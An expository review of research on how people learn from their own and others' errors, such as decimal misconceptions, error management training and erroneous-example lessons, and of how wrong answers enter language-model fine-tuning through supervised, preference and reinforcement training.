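# When People Learn from Studying Errors, and Whether the Same Conditions Hold for Fine-Tuning Language Models

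## What does it mean to study an error, for a person and for a language model?

Learning from errors means getting better at a task by making mistakes in it, or by studying mistakes that someone else made. Psychologists have long disagreed about its value. B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist, equated errors with punishment, which can inhibit behaviour but adds nothing to learning. Albert Bandura, who developed social-cognitive theory, wanted teachers to guide learners so that they avoided errors altogether. In the early 1990s, Michael Frese and other researchers on workplace training instead told trainees in courses on new software to expect errors and to learn from them. Keith and Frese recount this history and pool the studies that followed in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*.

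People who train language models face a similar choice. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To improve one, developers often collect worked answers from a stronger model, and some of those answers are wrong. According to *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026), developers usually keep the answers whose final result is correct and discard the rest. Some researchers now use the wrong ones too, and a few cite human learning as the reason. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) write that people make real progress by addressing errors that look plausible, and that the same principle applies to language models. Their experiments test a training method on models but not the analogy with people, which would require knowing what each kind of learner does with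 a wrong answer.

### A wrong belief about decimals

Many children think that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because it has more digits. In the University of Melbourne's *Prevalence and Persistence of Misconceptions*, which covers pupils at 12 schools, 74% of the 336 children in Year 4 (aged about nine or ten) treated longer decimals as larger. The share was 46% in Year 5, 33% in Year 6 and 5% in Year 10. *Inhibitory control and decimal number comparison in school-aged children* cites earlier work that found the same difficulty in adults.

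The belief follows the logic of whole numbers, where more digits always mean a larger number and 25 is more than 7. A child who reads decimals this way will probably expect 4.10 to come after 4.9, according to the University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers*. Some of these children go by length alone and pick 0.021 as larger than 0.21. Others read the digits after the point as a whole number and think 0.21 and 0.0021 are equal. Lessons can fail to correct these misreadings, because a child who compares only decimals of equal length, such as 0.25 and 0.70, still gets the right answer.

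### How a person can meet the error

One way a pupil can encounter the error "0.25 is larger than 0.7, because it has more digits" is to make it herself. Error management training relies on trainees making their own errors. The trainer gives them basic information and a hard task, and repeats slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" The trainer does not step in when something goes wrong, so trainees must be able to notice their errors. This is often easy with software, because a table either appears on the screen or does not. But when a child writes on paper that 0.25 is larger, nothing on the page shows that it is wrong.

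The pupil may instead read the sentence as someone else's work. Teachers have long used worked examples, which are problems shown with their full solutions for study. *Refuting Misconceptions* (Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) describes the less common erroneous example, whose solution contains a mistake for the pupil to find and correct. If nothing marks the mistake, a pupil who shares the misconception behind it has no reason to question it. The paper also reports that some educators fear such examples will lead pupils to make more errors.

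A cross beside the sentence removes that doubt. Adler's *Worked Examples* defines an incorrect worked example as one that shows a common mistake and labels it as a mistake. But a reader can know that an answer is wrong without knowing why. A child who learns only that 0.25 is the wrong choice could conclude that shorter decimals are larger. That rule is also false, though it gives the right answer here, and 19% of the Year 6 pupils in the University of Melbourne's data followed it.

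An explanation closes that gap by showing that 0.7 is seven tenths, while 0.25 is only two tenths and five hundredths. The teacher can give the explanation or draw it out of the pupil with a self-explanation prompt, a question about why a step is right or wrong. Sumeracki, in *Learning Math from Errors*, describes a lesson by Deanne Adams and colleagues that used such a prompt. A fictional pupil had continued the sequence 0.0, 0.4, 0.8 with .12 and .16. The real pupils typed in the correct numbers, 1.2 and 1.6, and then picked from a list what the fictional pupil must have believed, which was that digits after the decimal point behave like whole numbers. The researchers invented the pupil to avoid embarrassing anyone.

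Finally, the teacher can ask the learner to compare the wrong sentence with a correct one. Durkin (2009), in *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples*, had 74 fourth- and fifth-graders compare examples. Some compared a correct example with an incorrect one, and the others compared two correct ones. Because both groups made comparisons, the difference between them comes from the error.

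Few lessons use just one of these methods. The pupils in the Adams lesson knew that the answer was wrong, corrected it, explained it and received feedback, all within one exercise. A good result for "erroneous examples" therefore usually comes from several methods used together, and it takes further experiments to find out which of them caused it.

### How the same sentence enters a model's training

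Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers can include the sentence about 0.25 in that data in several ways, and the way they choose determines whether training makes the sentence more or less probable.

| Use of the wrong answer | What the developers supply | What happens to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target to imitate | The question, then the wrong answer | More probable |
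| Target with a label | The question with a note such as "incorrect solution", then the wrong answer | More probable after the note; without it, an open matter |
| Followed by a correction | The question, the wrong answer, then "No, 0.7 is larger" and the reason | More probable, as the opening of a longer text that corrects it |
| Rejected half of a pair | The question with both answers, and a mark on the better one | Less probable relative to the correct answer |
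| The model's own attempt, penalised | The question and a way to check answers | Less probable |

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned models to reproduce wrong reasoning without marking it as wrong. They list earlier projects that added markers or prefixes to wrong answers, and others in which a stronger model corrected them. Di and colleagues used wrong answers only as the rejected answer in each pair. Developers can also include a wrong example in a finished model's prompt, but this isn't training because it doesn't change the model.

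### What supervised fine-tuning measures

The first three rows of the table are all forms of supervised fine-tuning. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, and for a question *x* and a target answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, write it as

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

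To calculate the loss, we take the probability that the model gives to each target token after the question and the earlier target tokens, add up the logarithms of these probabilities, and change the sign. The loss is low when the model gives the target text a high probability. Each training step adjusts the model to make the target slightly more likely.

Suppose we ask a model whether 0.7 or 0.25 is larger, and treat each number as a single token. The model gives "0.7" a probability of 75% and "0.25" a probability of 20%. If the training file contains "0.7", the loss on that token is −log 0.75, or about 0.29. If the file contains "0.25", the loss is −log 0.20, or about 1.61. Training then pushes the model harder because the model gave that token a lower probability, not because the answer is false. If the model had started with the mistaken belief that 0.25 is larger, the correct answer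 would produce the larger loss.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) makes this clearer by describing the same loss in terms of a target distribution. At each position, the target is a probability of 1 for the token in the file and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. If the file contains the wrong answer "0.25", the correct answer "0.7" has a target probability of 0, just like any irrelevant word.

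So the formula has no term for whether a response is wrong. Woodward and colleagues call the target an "expert solution", but nothing in the arithmetic checks whether an expert wrote it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective of the model's original training. It is supervised because people have chosen the responses as correct. If they choose a wrong response, the same procedure trains the model to copy it, which is what the educators fear pupils will do with errors.

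The position of a label matters, even though the label does not change the formula. Each term in the sum depends only on earlier text, so a warning after a wrong answer cannot change the loss on that answer, whereas a human reader can go back and reconsider. If the warning comes before the answer, the model uses it to predict the answer, and may learn to produce the wrong answer mainly when it sees the warning. It may also learn to produce both together. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned a small model on insecure code under warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model then wrote insecure code in 76.7% of tests, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings.

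Developers can also choose which tokens count toward the loss. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models that learn to solve mathematics problems in Bangla, masks out the prompt so that only the response's tokens count. A label in the prompt then influences the model's predictions, but the model isn't trained to write the label. A developer could likewise put a wrong answer in the prompt and train only on its correction, so that no term in the loss would favour the error.

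### Training that compares or scores answers

Marking an answer as bad requires a different kind of training. In preference training, developers supply pairs of answers and label one in each pair as better. The update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The rejected answer need not be false. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the question is what malaria is, the chosen reply quotes a health agency's definition, and the rejected reply is "I don't know what malaria is."

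In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a question, and a program or another model gives each answer a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

The methods are more similar than they look. Woodward and colleagues show that, after some simplification, the part of their reinforcement learning loss for correct answers is the supervised fine-tuning loss with the model's own correct answers as targets. The part for wrong answers has the opposite sign. In either case, the judgement of right and wrong comes from outside the model. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, distinguishes preference training, where the judge is itself learned, from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where the judge is a program such as a unit test. A one-line program would be enough for the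 example of 0.25 and 0.7.

### How researchers measure what people gain

Studies of human learners use different tests, so researchers convert their results to an effect size. The most common effect size, *d*, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. A close variant, *g*, corrects for small samples. If the comparison group averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, then *d* = 0.44 means that the other group averages 64.4.

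Keith and Frese's overall result for error management training is an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, the average person with this training scores at about the 67th percentile of the comparison group, compared with the 50th if the training had no effect. A randomly chosen person with the training would outscore a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 62 times in 100. The difference is useful, though the groups overlap heavily. The comparison groups had also received a different kind of training, so 0.44 does not measure the gain over no training.

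Keith and Frese obtained the figure from a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which covered 24 studies with 2,183 participants. The average in a meta-analysis can hide wide variation. Four early studies of error management training found effects of about one standard deviation, while in a later study the trainees who followed step-by-step instructions did better by three quarters of a standard deviation. To explain such variation, researchers look for moderators, features of a study or its learners that change the size of the effect, such as the kind of task or what the learners already knew. Usually they group the studies by the feature and compare the average effects. Nobody assigned the studies to those groups at random, so a difference between the groups may come from something else that the studies in one group share.

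One possible moderator is the distance between the training and the test. Suppose a lesson taught a pupil to compare 0.25 and 0.7. Asking her to compare 0.38 and 0.6 tests near transfer, which Keith and Frese call analogical, because the same procedure works again. A question about the sequence 0.0, 0.4, 0.8 tests adaptive transfer, because its structure differs and she has to rework what she learned. This distance is separate from difficulty, since a time limit would make the comparisons harder but they would still test near transfer.

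Studies of language models similarly distinguish questions on the subject of the training data from out-of-domain questions, which come from another subject. Tian and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned models on mathematics and tested them on MMLU, an exam that spans many academic fields. The two distinctions match only loosely, because the pupil with the sequence is still working with decimals rather than a new subject. Studies of models also use different units. They mostly report the percentage of correct answers, and a gain of five percentage points has no fixed equivalent in *d*.

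## Do people learn more when training invites them to make errors?

People often learn more when training invites them to make errors, but the gain appears mainly after the training, on tasks that differ from the ones they practised. During the training, people who are free to make errors do no better than people who follow instructions. Most of the evidence comes from short computer courses.

### A session, step by step

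In *Self-Regulation in Error Management Training* (2005), Keith and Frese taught 55 university students to make slides with PowerPoint. None had used the program before, and each attended a two-and-a-half-hour session alone. The students first read a two-page manual about the menus and toolbars, then made a simple slide from written instructions while saying aloud whatever came to mind. The researchers recorded these remarks throughout the training to learn how the students were thinking.

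In the main part of the training, students had 15 minutes to reproduce a printed slide of rectangles, triangles, stars and text boxes. They then reproduced a second slide, which contained a table. Students in the error-avoidant group had a sheet that explained every step, and the experimenter told them that following it was the quickest way to learn the main functions. Students in error management training had no such sheet. They worked beside a poster stating that errors are a natural part of learning, that errors show what one can still learn, and that "there is always a way to leave the error situation". The experimenter repeated these slogans but helped only when a student could not continue, for instance after accidentally closing the file. Everyone knew how to undo a step, so most mistakes were easy to reverse.

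The error management students made more errors. They each made about 21 remarks that something had not worked, compared with about 9 in the error-avoidant group.

All the students then had 36 minutes to reproduce the same three harder slides without the manual, and the experimenter told them to now show what they had learned. Some parts of the slides called for functions they had practised, such as inserting a table of a slightly different size, and the groups did about equally well on these. Other parts, such as a bar chart, called for functions that nobody had practised, and on these the students from error management training did better by 0.75 standard deviations. That figure is adjusted for earlier computer experience, because the error-avoidant group happened to know more of the relevant functions beforehand. Without the adjustment, the link between the type of training and performance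 on the new functions is not statistically significant.

*Integrating Errors into the Training Process*, by Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues, describes the early pilot sessions that led to the slogans. Trainees who ran into errors sometimes became deeply frustrated and felt trapped. They also tended not to look at the screen, so they missed information that would have helped them. Frese's group wrote a slogan for each of these reactions, such as "Look at the screen". In one course, the trainers gave every trainee a frustrating task that nobody had solved in advance trials, which was to type the name of a Danish coin in a 1980s word processor.

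### What 24 studies found together

Keith and Frese later pooled this experiment with 23 others and found the overall effect of 0.44 standard deviations. They sorted the studies in four ways to see where the method works. In the table, the 90% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Studies included | Number of studies | Participants | Effect (*d*) | 90% interval |
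|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 2,183 | 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.61 |
| Performance measured during training | 4 | 505 | −0.15 | −0.47 to 0.17 |
| Performance measured on a later test | 20 | 1,678 | 0.56 | 0.40 to 0.73 |
| Tasks similar to those practised | 13 | 1,647 | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Tasks with a new structure | 11 | 536 | 0.80 | 0.56 to 1.05 |
| Task gives unclear feedback | 7 | 1,005 | 0.19 | −0.10 to 0.49 |
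| Task gives clear feedback | 17 | 1,178 | 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.76 |
| Compared with step-by-step instruction | 16 | 1,257 | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.77 |
| Compared with exploration without encouragement | 13 | 1,158 | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.37 |

Five studies count in both of the last two rows because they had both kinds of comparison group.

Error management training made no clear difference on average to performance during practice, which is unsurprising, since people with step-by-step instructions rarely lose time on errors. *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, Keith's doctoral dissertation, includes an experiment with 110 students that measured performance both during and after training, which is better evidence than a comparison between studies. Students who followed instructions did better during the training, so a trainer who judged error management training at that point would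 probably drop it. But the students who had been free to make errors did better on new tasks afterwards.

The largest difference in the table is between similar tasks, at 0.20, and structurally new ones, at 0.80. Part of it may be an artefact. The 11 studies with new tasks averaged 49 participants, compared with 127 in the 13 studies with similar tasks, and small studies more easily produce large effects by chance. When a study had tests of several difficulties, Keith and Frese also counted only the hardest, where they expected the most benefit. But the PowerPoint experiment found the same difference within a single test, which small samples in other studies cannot explain. If the difference is real, a company that needs staff to carry out one fixed procedure has little reason to use the method. Keith and Frese note that teaching the procedure directly may work as well and take less time.

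The result on feedback is inconclusive. Keith and Frese expected the method to work only where people can see their errors from the task itself. The average effect was larger with clear feedback (0.56) than with unclear feedback (0.19), but a difference of this size could have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.08). The two raters also agreed less about how clear each task's feedback was than about the other features. And clear feedback may help the comparison groups just as much.

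Searching a database is one of the tasks with unclear feedback, because a beginner cannot easily tell whether the records that come up are the right ones. Two studies of this task found opposite results, but they used different comparison groups. Debowski, Wood and Bandura found that error management training did 0.73 standard deviations worse than guided practice in which a trainer corrected errors at once, while Wood and colleagues found that it did 0.69 standard deviations better than exploration without guidance.

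The other clear result against the method came from Gully and colleagues, who used a computer simulation of decision-making. Their error management group did 0.44 standard deviations worse than people who also explored but were told either to avoid errors or nothing about them.

The evidence has other limits. Of the 24 studies, 21 taught software or database search, and the other three used decision simulations on a computer. No study had an untrained control group, and none measured how people later performed at work. However, all but one assigned people to groups at random. The meta-analysis also included eleven unpublished studies, so its average is less likely to be high only because researchers didn't publish disappointing results. No later meta-analysis of this kind of training seems to have replaced it, and researchers still cited it in 2026.

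### Does it help to praise errors?

The last row of the table comes closest to separating the effect of encouraging errors from the effect of exploration, because the comparison groups also explored. The effect is small, at 0.19. Keith and Frese tested only for a difference in the direction they expected. A test for a difference in either direction would give a *p*-value of about 0.09, which most researchers would not count as significant.

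Heimbeck and colleagues found a larger effect when they separated the two parts in a single experiment. They taught 87 students to use a spreadsheet in three groups of 29. One group explored with the slogans, one explored without them, and one followed detailed instructions. On tasks of medium difficulty right after the training, the groups averaged 8.7 points with the slogans, 6.5 without them and 5.6 with instructions. On difficult tasks a week later, they averaged 3.5, 2.1 and 1.6. Exploring without the slogans was not reliably better than following instructions. The experimenter also responded differently to the two exploring groups when students asked for help. She reminded those in the slogan group to learn from their errors, but told those in the other group only that she could not help.

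Telling people to learn from their errors may be enough, without encouraging them to make any. In *Examining the Impact of Error Encouragement on Training Outcomes*, Lyons (2014) told some learners to avoid errors as best they could but to learn from any they made. On a complex decision task, these learners did about as well as those in standard error management training, and both groups did better on new problems than people in error-avoidant training. But on a task of fine hand movements, the mixed message led to worse results than either of the other two methods.

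Some teachers in medicine worry that praising errors will make students careless. *Safety management within the scope of teaching practical clinical skills* (Schmidt, Schauwinhold and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 430 first-year students learning to resuscitate a patient. All of them saw the correct procedure before practising on a manikin. One group saw a video and posters presenting errors as an important part of learning, a second group was instructed in the same way to avoid errors, and a third received no message about errors.

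A week later, 63.8% of the students who had been told that errors are useful pressed the chest to the correct depth, compared with 40.5% of those told to avoid errors and 40.4% of those told neither. Most of this advantage existed before the training, when the figures were 46.4%, 27.2% and 34.5%. The encouraged students improved by about 17 percentage points, those told to avoid errors by 13, and those told neither by 6. The encouraged students had no such advantage in the speed of their compressions. There was no sign that the encouragement did harm, but the trial is weak evidence that it helped.

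### A trial with doctors reading head scans

If the slogans add only a little, errors may be useful in themselves. To test this, researchers need to compare people who are equally active but make different numbers of errors. Aliaga, Bavolek and colleagues (2024) did this in *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation*. They studied emergency medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) at seven American programmes who were learning to spot bleeding and raised pressure in computed tomography (CT) scans of the head.

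The researchers randomly assigned 212 residents to three versions of a one-hour online course, all with the same nine cases and written explanations. In two versions, the residents looked through each scan and answered questions about it before reading the explanation. The questions were difficult in one version (which type of bleeding the scan showed and where, for example) and easy in the other (whether there was any bleeding, for example). In the third version, the residents read the explanation first and answered no questions.

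As intended, residents with difficult questions got more answers wrong (51.4%) than those with easy questions (15.8%). Everyone then took a test with 18 more cases. Some resembled the training cases, while in others the residents had to apply what they had learned to scans that looked quite different.

| Version of the course | Assigned | Took the test | Score on new kinds of case (95% interval) | Score on familiar kinds of case |
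|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult questions, then explanation | 70 | 45 | 60.6% (56.1 to 65.1) | 75.1% |
| Easy questions, then explanation | 71 | 48 | 45.2% (39.9 to 50.6) | 73.6% |
| Explanation only | 71 | 57 | 40.9% (36.0 to 45.7) | 74.4% |

The three versions gave nearly the same results on familiar cases. On new cases, residents who had faced difficult questions scored 15 points higher than those who had faced easy questions. Judging by the published intervals, that is about 0.9 standard deviations, close to the 0.80 that Keith and Frese found for structurally new tasks. Easy questions had no clear benefit over reading the explanation, so actively answering questions was not enough by itself.

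Aliaga and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. They attributed 87.2% of the advantage of difficult questions over easy ones to the number of errors in training. This figure is less conclusive than it sounds because the researchers randomly assigned the difficulty of the questions, and the errors followed from it so closely that the effects of the two are hard to separate. A resident who had to name the type of bleeding and say where it was also got practice in looking closely, even when the answer was right. The trial shows that hard questions followed by an explanation beat easy ones, and it supports but does not prove the idea that the errors themselves were responsible.

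Dropout is another concern. Only 150 of the 212 residents took the test: 64% of those given difficult questions, 68% of those given easy ones and 80% of those given none. The residents who persisted with the question versions may have been more motivated than the rest, which could exaggerate their lead over the residents who only read explanations. Dropout can hardly explain the gap between difficult and easy questions, though, since both of those groups lost about a third of their members. The researchers gave no test before the course and did not supervise the one after it. If residents shared answers, the true differences would be larger than the measured ones. The test came straight after the course, so nobody knows how long the advantage lasted.

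The benefit also depended on seniority, which the researchers had not expected. With easy questions or none, more senior residents did better on the new cases. With difficult questions, first-year residents scored highest, followed by second-years and then senior residents. The first-years had also made the most errors in training, and in a further analysis this accounted for 40.9% of the effect of seniority. Aliaga and colleagues suggest that junior doctors may find it easier to accept their mistakes, or that the questions were too easy to make the senior ones think. This version of the course had only 14 to 16 people at each level, and the researchers planned the analysis after seeing the result, so the finding should be tested in another trial before it is relied on.

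The trial might not count as error management training by Keith and Frese's definition, because the article describes difficult questions and detailed explanations but no slogans in praise of errors. If the residents heard no such slogans, people can benefit from errors without being told to welcome them, at least when a good explanation follows at once.

### Why might errors help?

Keith and Frese designed the PowerPoint experiment to test two explanations. One is emotion control, or keeping frustration and worry from distracting people from the task. The other is metacognition, or planning, monitoring and evaluating one's own work. People who make errors in training practice both, while those who follow correct instructions need neither until the test, when the instructions are gone.

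Keith and Frese measured metacognition by counting each student's spoken remarks about planning or checking. After the test, they measured emotion control with a questionnaire that included statements such as "I calmly considered how I could continue the task". Students in error management training scored higher on both measures, and students with higher scores did better on the new functions. Once Keith and Frese took both measures into account, the type of training no longer predicted performance.

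This may not settle the question. Students who had just done badly on the test may have remembered being less calm than they were, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also didn't randomly assign calmness or planning, so both could be signs of successful learning instead of its cause. The experiment partly tested this by giving some of the error management students a list of questions to ask themselves, such as what they were trying to achieve and what they already knew that might help. These students did ask themselves more such questions, but they did not perform significantly better than the other error management students. Lyons measured metacognition and emotion control in two later studies, and neither explained the results in either study.

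The emotional explanation would also limit any comparison with language models, because fine-tuning has no step in which a trainer reassures the learner. The other explanations concern information, so they could in principle apply to language models too.

One possible explanation is the order of events. In the CT trial, the residents tried to solve each case before they read how to solve it. Researchers who study problem solving before instruction, sometimes called productive failure, think such attempts help learners recall what they already know, discover what they don't know, and then notice the important features of the problem when the explanation comes. *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration* (Wong, 2023) cites an experiment by Manu Kapur that fits this account. Students who had worked out their own wrong solutions before a lesson understood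 the idea better, and applied it better to new problems, than students who had evaluated other students' wrong solutions beforehand.

Aliaga and colleagues report that error management training had no advantage for veterinary students learning to analyse blood smears, which may show what happens without these conditions. All the students received instruction before they practised, and the feedback told them only whether an answer was right or wrong. The two groups therefore had much the same experience, and the students who made errors learned little about why their answers were wrong.

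### Making errors on purpose

A learner can also make an error while knowing the right answer. Wong tested this in three experiments, each with 40 students in Singapore. The students studied two short scientific texts, one on cyclones and one on vaccines, for 25 minutes each. With one text, they rewrote every sentence with a plausible error, crossed the error out and wrote in the correct term. Given "Bats are mammals that fly", for example, a student might write that bats are birds and then change "birds" back to "mammals". With the other text, they replaced a term with a correct alternative, such as "warm-blooded animals with fur" for "mammals". Both methods made students think of something new to write, so they differed only in the deliberate error.

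In the first experiment, the students remembered an average of 11.6 of 45 ideas from the text with deliberate errors and 9.1 from the other, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. The second experiment tested whether they could apply the ideas in a distant field. One question was how controlled burning prevents forest fires, given that it relies on the same principle as vaccination. The students answered an average of 2.85 of 4 questions correctly after making errors and 2.23 after writing correct alternatives (*d* = 0.49). Each question included the relevant idea, so the students had to apply it but did not have to see the connection themselves.

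The third experiment used a stronger comparison task. For one of the texts, students found and corrected errors that earlier participants had made, and also wrote correct alternatives of their own. Students still did better after making their own errors, with 2.80 correct answers compared with 2.03 (*d* = 0.61). Wong concludes that people have to make the error themselves, and that seeing it next to its correction is not enough. However, the students who corrected other people's errors had more to do in the same 25 minutes, which may have left them less time to think about each sentence.

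The students had the correct sentence in front of them, so these results count against the view that errors help only by revealing what a person doesn't know. Thinking of a plausible error may make students work out what a concept excludes, and it may also make the correction more memorable. Wong's experiments do not show which of these happened. Few students noticed the benefit. After the test in the second experiment, 34 of the 40 rated writing correct alternatives as at least as effective as making errors, although only 6 had scored higher with it.

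Deliberate errors did not help in a recent trial of practical training. In *Deliberate Error-Based Learning in Dental Radiography*, Yeung, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) studied 87 dental students in Hong Kong who were learning to take X-ray images of teeth on a model head. After a demonstration and an hour of practice, some students spent 15 minutes producing faulty images on purpose and then correcting them, while the others spent the same time watching slides about common faults. On a ten-question knowledge test, the students who had produced faulty images improved by 1.7 points and the others by 2.0. Image quality hardly changed in either group, and none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

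Yeung and colleagues offer several reasons. More than 90% of the images were acceptable before the lesson, which left little room for improvement. A student also cannot see that an image is faulty until a scanner reads the plate, whereas someone working in PowerPoint sees the result at once. The final task was nearly the same as the first, with the same model head and equipment. Based on Keith and Frese's average for similar tasks, we would expect an effect of only about 0.20, and a trial would need nearly 800 students to detect that reliably.

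## Do people learn from errors that someone else made?

People can learn from other people's errors, but on average they learn only slightly more than they would from correct examples or from solving problems themselves. The benefit is larger when learners receive an explanation of the error or are asked to explain it themselves.

*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) gives the broadest estimate. It combines 177 effect sizes from 42 papers on experiments in which some learners studied erroneous examples while others studied correct ones or solved problems. Learners who studied erroneous examples scored an average of 0.136 standard deviations higher, which would place the average one at about the 55th percentile of the comparison group.

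An experiment would need about 1,700 learners to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, so many experiments will miss it even if it is real. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues, for example, compared two computer tutors for fractions, one with erroneous examples and one with ordinary problems. Students improved with both, and the difference between the tutors was not significant. Some lessons may still work much better than average, so it helps to look at one closely.

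### A lesson on decimals, tested twice

In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (2014), Adams, McLaren and colleagues compared the lesson in which a fictional pupil misunderstood decimals to ordinary problem solving among 208 middle school pupils.

Both groups used a computer program to work through the same problems, such as putting decimals in order or placing them on a number line. The pupils given erroneous examples corrected the fictional pupil's solution and answered three or four multiple-choice questions about the error, the correct solution and the principle behind it. The other pupils solved the problem themselves and answered one or two questions about the correct solution. In both groups, the program marked each answer immediately and did not let pupils continue until they had corrected their mistakes. Every third problem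 was ordinary practice, which was the same for both groups.

The groups did not differ significantly on a test straight after the lesson. A week later, the pupils who had studied errors scored 0.62 standard deviations higher. They were also better at judging which of their own test answers were right (*d* = 0.49), although they liked the lesson less than the other group did.

*Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples* (McLaren, Adams and Mayer, 2015) repeated the experiment with 390 pupils. *More confusion and frustration, better learning* (Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues) then analysed both sets of pupils together, 598 in all. The effects in the table are adjusted for what the pupils knew before the lesson.

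| Test | Score after solving problems | Score after studying errors | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the lesson | 64% | 67% | 0.14 |
| One week later | 68% | 73% | 0.27 |

The difference on the immediate test could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.14), but the difference a week later is unlikely to be (*p* < 0.001). The combined advantage after a week is less than half of what the first experiment found, so the larger replication probably produced a weaker result. However, the researchers may have calculated the two figures differently.

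Teachers had agreed not to cover decimals during that week, so their lessons should not explain why the gap widened. Richey and colleagues suggest that routine practice raises performance quickly, but that learners retain more from struggling with something they do not understand. People who make errors themselves during training also show the benefit only after training ends. If this pattern is common, experiments that test learners only at the end of a lesson will miss much of the effect of erroneous examples.

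The advantage also varied across the four misconceptions in the lesson. The next table shows the pupils' gains, in percentage points, from the test before the lesson to the test a week after it.

| Misconception | Gain after solving problems | Gain after studying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Longer decimals are larger | 17 | 20 |
| Shorter decimals are larger | 13 | 18 |
| The digits on each side of the point are separate numbers, so 1.9 + 0.2 = 1.11 | 11 | 11 |
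| Decimals between 0 and 1 are less than 0 | 8 | 15 |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. For the belief that 0.25 is larger than 0.7, studying someone else's error had no clear advantage over solving problems, possibly because this misconception is the most common at that age. Pupils who solved problems struggled with it more than with the other three, so they probably made the error themselves and the program corrected it.

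The pupils who studied errors answered about twice as many explanation questions as the others, so the extra explaining may have helped them more than the errors did. The researchers also left out 119 pupils who had not finished in time. If this removed more slow workers from the group with the longer exercises, that group's results would look better than they should.

### Does confusion help people learn from errors?

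Being told that a plausible answer is wrong can be confusing, and some psychologists think that confusion makes people process a problem more deeply. Richey and colleagues tested this idea with data from the decimal lessons. The lessons were already over, so they looked for signs of confusion in the program's record of every answer and how long it took.

Two researchers read 1,600 of these records, each covering one pupil's work on one problem, and judged whether the pupil seemed confused or frustrated. They treated the two feelings as one because they could not distinguish them using the records. A computer program trained on their judgements then labelled all 27,439 records.

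By this measure, pupils were confused or frustrated on about 34% of the problems with erroneous examples and 25% of the ordinary ones (*d* = 0.54). But pupils with more confusion tended to score lower after the lesson, even when compared with pupils who had the same score before it. Richey and colleagues conclude that studying errors probably helped despite the confusion and not because of it.

The way confusion was measured makes both results less certain. The strongest sign of confusion was the number of wrong attempts, so a pupil who understood less would almost automatically count as more confused. The exercises with erroneous examples also had four or five steps, while the ordinary ones had two or three, which gave pupils more chances to go wrong. The link between confusion and low scores was somewhat weaker among the pupils who studied errors, but this difference explained only about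 1% of the variation in scores.

The finding is still useful to teachers as a warning not to treat a class's confusion or contentment as evidence that a lesson on errors is working. The pupils in the first experiment preferred the lesson that taught them less.

### Are correct examples better?

A second meta-analysis seems to give less support for studying errors. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies of worked examples, most of which were correct. The average effect on mathematics performance was 0.48 standard deviations. Studies that used only correct examples found larger effects than studies that used incorrect ones, alone or with correct ones.

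| | Alemdag and colleagues | Barbieri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What learners studied | Erroneous examples | Worked examples, mostly correct |
| What the comparison group did | Studied correct examples or solved problems | Mostly solved problems |
| Subject | Not only mathematics | Mathematics |
| Papers and effect sizes | 42 and 177 | 43 and 181 |
| Average effect (*g*) | 0.136 | 0.48 |
| Role of explanation | Larger effect when the lesson explained the error or prompted learners to do so | Smaller effect when the lesson prompted learners to explain |

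The two averages are consistent because they use different comparison groups. Suppose that pupils who only solve problems average 60 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and that pupils with correct examples average 64.8. If pupils with erroneous examples average 62, they are 0.20 standard deviations ahead of the first group and 0.28 behind the second. The same lesson would then count as a success or a failure depending on which group an experiment used for comparison. In a separate study, Barbieri (2023) describes earlier research as showing "a positive effect of incorrect worked examples on mathematics learning", but correct examples could still have a larger effect.

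It is less certain that correct examples are better. The best evidence would come from experiments that randomly assign some learners to correct examples and others to incorrect ones. Barbieri and colleagues instead compared results across studies, many of which had only one kind of example. They cite three experiments on incorrect examples that they did not include in their analysis, one of them from a 2012 article on decimals by Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson. They may have left such experiments out because they had no group that simply solved problems. If so, their analysis excludes some of the most direct comparisons of correct and incorrect examples.

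The result also seems to depend on which studies are included. Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues (2022) presented an earlier version of the analysis on a poster with the same title. It covered 40 articles, only seven of which included incorrect examples, and found no significant difference between types of example. The final version covered 43 articles and found a significant difference.

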